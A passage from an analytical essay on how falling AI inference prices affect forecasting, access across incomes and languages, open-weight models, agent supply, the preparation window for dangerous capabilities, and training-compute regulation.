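| Average: 13-fold a year | $77 | $6 | 14 months |
| Low end of the MIT range: 5-fold a year | $200 | $40 | 22 months |
| Two-year-old capability: 4.7-fold a year | $213 | $45 | 23 months |
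| Better chips only: 1.49-fold a year | $671 | $450 | 7.5 years |

The first row assumes that the log rate slows steadily over two years between the values Roodman and Bye report. Applying their 13-fold average throughout would overestimate the future price of a job that AI has only just learned to do, and underestimate the price of one it has done for two years. A forecast therefore needs to account for how long AI has been able to do the job.

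The last row shows the case where software stops improving and providers pass on all their hardware savings. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Prices could fall even more slowly for a while, since the cost of renting chips rose during 2026.

### Ranges and backtests

Prices also fall unevenly. Zhu's index dropped in a few steps when new models arrived, then did not fall between January and July 2026. If a similar seven-month pause interrupted a 13-fold annual decline, the $1,000 job would cost $26 after two years instead of $6. With a fivefold annual decline, it would cost about $100. Hardware improves in bursts too. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

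A forecast for a newly possible $1,000 job might therefore run from $3 to $100 after two years. That range is a judgement, and a published confidence interval can't replace it. Zhu's 95% interval for the rate of decline, 0.11 to 0.89 a year, would put token purchases that cost $1,000 today at $169 to $803 after two years. But that interval covers only uncertainty about the decline over 18 past months, not the chance that the next two years will be different.

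Backtesting shows how wrong such forecasts tend to be:

1. Choose a past date and discard every price, score and model that appeared after it.
2. Fit the trend to the remaining data.
3. Forecast the price 6, 12 and 24 months later.
4. Record the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual price.
5. Repeat from other dates and for other scores.
6. Make the range wide enough to have contained the actual price as often as intended.

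The six fictitious models used earlier illustrate the procedure. The price of a 70% score fell 15-fold in the year to January 2026, from 30 cents to 2 cents. Continuing that trend gives 0.52 cents for July 2026, which is 29% above the actual price of 0.4 cents. A forecast made in July 2025, based on only two prices, would have been 42% too high for July 2026. These errors are small because the invented prices fall smoothly.

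Extrapolating from real data can produce far larger errors. In Epoch AI's 2025 series, the price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond fell about 240-fold a year until February 2025, when it reached 18 cents per million tokens. At that rate, it would have fallen to about five thousandths of a cent 18 months later. Yet the small model that DeepSeek launched in April 2026 cost 17.5 cents per million tokens on a 3:1 blend. A cheaper model may well have matched the old score, but it is very unlikely that one did so at a price thousands of times lower.

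A backtest has to keep the scores for which no cheaper model appeared, because dropping them would leave only the cases where the price fell. It should also use the benchmark scores available at the time, because later corrections can change which models passed the threshold. A complicated model is of little use if it can't forecast better than both of two simple rules, one that the price stays the same and the other that it falls 13-fold a year.

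The formula also needs a starting price. A capability that no model has yet reached doesn't have one, so the forecaster first has to estimate when a model will reach it and how much it will cost to use at first. Errors in estimating that date can easily exceed errors in estimating the later price decline.

### Two effects of greater efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper AI. Through the access effect, more people can reach a given level of performance because it requires less spending. Through the performance effect, a given amount of spending buys better performance. The richest developers benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone, so they can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

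Their model concerns the cost of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to recognise images in a standard test with 93% accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. They write performance as a function of spending:

performance = f(h(spending))

The function h converts dollars into computation, and f converts computation into performance. Better chips improve h, and better algorithms improve f. The same reasoning applies to inference if "spending" means what a buyer pays for one task.

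In Gundlach and colleagues' regression for GPQA Diamond, scores rose by 0.57 logits for each tenfold increase in cost and by 0.68 logits a year at constant cost. By a rough calculation, a buyer who spends $100 per question gets scores 1.14 logits higher than one who spends $1, which is equal to about 20 months of progress. Both buyers' scores improve at the same rate, so this gap does not shrink.

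The gap in scores does shrink. If the $1 buyer starts at 50% and the $100 buyer at 76%, three years later they score 89% and 96%. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once a cheap model does a job nearly perfectly, a better one adds little, so poorer users have in effect caught up. Many everyday jobs, such as sorting invoices, probably have such a ceiling.

In other jobs, such as trading or litigation, a small advantage over an opponent can decide the outcome, so the buyer with the weaker model may lose even though that model improves every year. Leaders can also widen the gap by spending more, as buyers did in November 2026 if they moved to Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record but cost more.

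### Open models and home computers

Developers can speed up access by publishing a model's parameters, making it "open-weight", because others then don't have to pay to train it. The open-weight lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a score and the first open-weight model to reach it. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, so an open-weight model seven points behind would trail by six months.

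The lag depends heavily on the test. For example, the best open-weight model fell much further behind the leader when Artificial Analysis gave more weight to private tests in its index. A lag estimated from a familiar public test likely understates the lag on unfamiliar work.

Tabarrok argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models also get cheaper at every level of performance. Revenue figures give this some support. Stewart reports that six leading Chinese AI companies, from a sector that publishes many open models, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue understates how much open models are used, because their tokens are cheap and a developer may earn nothing when another company hosts its model or a customer runs it privately.

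Some open models are small enough to run at home. The 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. In August 2026 it scored 52 on the index, between the scores earlier that summer of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (46) and GPT-5.5 (55). By that measure, models that run on home computers were only months behind some of the most capable commercial models.

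The lag is probably longer for harder work. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, with 21 billion and 117 billion parameters. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token, so letting the smaller model reason for longer on a home computer would not have closed the gap. But on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token. A comparison of only two models is suggestive at best.

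Running a model at home is rarely the cheapest option. Suppose a suitable computer costs $2,000 and lasts three years. The same money would buy 10 billion tokens of GPT-6 Luna at 20 cents per million, or about 9 million a day for three years. Even with free electricity, the owner would have to process more than 100 tokens a second, day and night, to save money. Privacy, and access that no company can withdraw, are stronger reasons to own the hardware.

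Hardware prices also rose for home users in 2026, because data centres were buying up the memory chips that phones and computers need too. If more expensive parts raised the price of the $2,000 computer to $2,600, its owner would need to process about 12 million tokens a day to break even. Falling token prices and rising device prices both make hosted models cheaper relative to running a model at home, so access increasingly depends on the companies that run hosted models.

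### Other limits on access

A low token price helps only those who can buy at that price. Many people use AI through a subscription, and when a company's costs fall, it may raise the usage limit instead of lowering the fee. Heavy users then get more for their money, but someone who asks a few questions a week gains nothing. If a plan costs $100 a month in every country, it takes a quarter of the income of someone who earns $400 a month.

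AI also becomes cheaper than a person later where wages are lower. Erol and colleagues estimated that an expert's work on a competition mathematics problem costs $20 at American rates and $4.55 at Indian rates. If the AI's price falls 13-fold a year, it drops below the Indian figure about seven months after the American one. If it falls fivefold a year, the delay is 11 months.

Language can add a similar delay. A tokenizer usually represents common strings from its training text as single tokens, so it splits text in languages that are rare in that training text into more pieces. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English for the same content, its speakers pay three times as much for input and output. At a 13-fold annual price decline, they reach any given price five months later than English speakers. They can also fit only a third as much text in the longest prompt the model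 accepts, and may reach their plan's usage limit sooner. Researchers can measure the difference by running translations of the same documents through the tokenizer, as they would when a provider changes its tokenizer.

Location can matter more than any of these costs, because a company can decline to sell in a country and a government can block a service. Falling prices don't help the people excluded unless someone hosts an open-weight model they can reach.

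Shortages of computing power also limit access. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Providers then have to ration service through usage limits or, as DeepSeek does, through higher prices at busy times. A buyer who needs an answer immediately may therefore benefit less from falling prices than one who can wait until night.

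### More use, slower growth in spending

Cheaper AI can lead buyers to use more of it, spend less on it, or both. Phillips reports that AI use surged in 2026 while the growth of spending on it slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that businesses can get a lot of work done with fairly cheap models, and that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest.

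The two trends are compatible. Ramp's average price fell from $1.15 to 68 cents per million tokens between March and September, so a customer's spending rises only if its token use grows by more than 69%. If use doubles, spending rises by 18%.

Investors who expect cheap AI to bring high revenue often cite the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century, the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it in total. In AI, the equivalent of coal is computation, which produces tokens. If the paradox holds for AI, the world will use more computation in total as each task needs less. That would not guarantee higher revenue, which also depends on price.

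The evidence from 2026 fits that prediction. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while the raw computing power of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Chip rents rose despite this new capacity, so demand for computation must have grown at least as fast as supply. But some of that demand came from training, and better models would have attracted customers even at constant prices.

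When prices fall, revenue rises only if the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%, is above 1. The 2026 data aren't enough to determine the elasticity, because the average price fell partly as customers switched to cheaper models, and more businesses adopted AI at the same time. Ramp also sees only the payments it handles, so a firm that moved its work to an open model on its own servers would seem to have cut its use of AI.

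AI companies are still expanding quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year. The investment pays off only if customers find enough uses for the additional compute.

### How many agents the chips could run

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how much work AI agents could do. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component of AI chips, from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, measured in units of Nvidia's GB300. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model.

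| Models | Agents at once | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 30–170 million | 140–700 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The last column compares only hours. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times as many as a person who works 40. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips can run at least 11 times as many DeepSeek agents as frontier ones, so even when every model gets cheaper, there is still a choice between better work for some users and basic work for many.

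These figures are upper limits on supply because they assume that all the chips run agents, when companies also need chips for training. If a fifth of the computation went to agents that customers pay for, there would be 6 million to 34 million frontier agents. Delays in building data centres would reduce that number further, at least for a time.

An hour of an agent's time also isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, because agents can work much faster but their work is less reliable. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own office, and none of them met Epoch's standard for employees. People therefore have to spend some of the time that agents save on supervising them.

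The largest uncertainty is whether customers would want so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that selling a fifth of the computation at current prices would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

Current prices are unlikely to last that long. If the average price of a token kept falling as fast as it did for Ramp's customers between March and September 2026, the same number of tokens would bring in $1 trillion after 11 to 19 months. The chips could then be fully used and still bring in far less than the higher estimates. A glut of agents would improve access, because providers would have to cut prices to find users.

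### The time to prepare for dangerous capabilities

Harmful uses of AI also become cheaper. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons, to appear first in models from the largest developers and then spread as efficiency improves. Governments and companies can use the time in between to prepare, but falling inference prices can shorten it.

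Suppose an attack first becomes possible at a cost of $1 million per attempt, and many more people could afford it at $1,000. That thousandfold drop takes 2.7 years if the price falls 13-fold a year and 4.3 years if it falls fivefold a year. It also takes 2.7 years if the annual decline starts at 75-fold, slows to 4.7-fold over the first two years, and then stays there. An attack that usually needs many attempts would take longer to become affordable.

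Price is only one barrier. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. It loses those controls if it publishes the model's parameters, and Pilz and colleagues point out that this cannot be undone. An open model with the same capability could therefore end the preparation period immediately, regardless of the trend in prices.

Before attackers can afford the best models, defenders can use them, for example to find and repair flaws in widely used software. Later price declines also help defenders, since a small charity could then afford the search that only a large company could pay for at first. But each organisation still has to install the repairs. Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers even when defenders have better models. In those fields, they want governments to respond early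 and to be able to restrict the spread of the capability itself.

### Rules based on training compute

Several proposals would regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them. Ruiloba Portilla analyses one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which focuses on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's technical governance team wants countries to agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to do so safely. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and oversight for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

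The limits work only if training computation is a good guide to what a model can do. Ord gives two reasons to doubt that it will remain one. A developer could keep a model under the limit and make it more capable by letting it reason for longer. The developer could also use that longer reasoning to produce better training data, train a stronger model of the same size on that data, and repeat the process.

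Ruiloba Portilla thinks the limits can work despite the first objection. In his data, scores level off once models use enough tokens, and models with more training score higher at any number of tokens. He estimates that a developer who cuts training computation by a factor of 10 needs about 25 times as much computation for inference to compensate. He wrote the analysis during a fellowship with the MIRI team but speaks only for himself.

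His own example implies an increase smaller than 25-fold. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The less-trained models are probably smaller as well, so each token takes less computation. If they have about a third of the parameters, running them to reach the same score takes only about five times as much computation.

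The levelling-off is also weaker evidence than it looks, because scores have to flatten as they approach 100% and the comparison uses different models at the settings their developers chose. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the token budget at which scores peak has generally grown over time, so longer reasoning may stop helping at a higher budget in 2028 than in 2026.

Still, using more inference to get around a strict limit on training compute would be expensive. Ord worries that longer reasoning could make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations as capable as one trained with 10²⁷. If each factor of 10 in training compute takes 14 times as many tokens to replace, this would take about 3,000 times as many, though the tradeoff may not hold over so wide a range. Prices that fell 13-fold a year would cancel that extra cost in about three years. But new models drive much of the decline, and the agreement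 would restrict them. With only the 49% annual improvement in chips, cancelling the extra cost would take about 20 years.

Ruiloba Portilla is less reassuring about Ord's second objection. He estimates that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis index at a given score falls by a median of 73-fold a year. The estimate is fragile, since weighting the trends by their precision changes it to 32,000-fold, or to 27-fold without one outlier. Even a 27-fold fall would let developers produce reasoning for use as training data far more cheaply each year. A rule that counts only the final training run would miss the computation used to produce that data. His evidence shows that the method is becoming affordable, but not that any developer has made the cycle work.

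A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. For image recognition, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that pace, after three years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that had previously needed 16 times as many. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold the permitted capability constant.

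Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments also require tests of dangerous capabilities and monitor large-scale use of AI. Test budgets should reflect future prices. If an attacker can spend $100 per attempt and prices fall 13-fold a year, in two years that $100 will buy what costs $16,900 today. A developer that plans to publish a model's parameters should therefore test it with about $16,900 per attempt, because it can't withdraw the model once the attack costs only $100.
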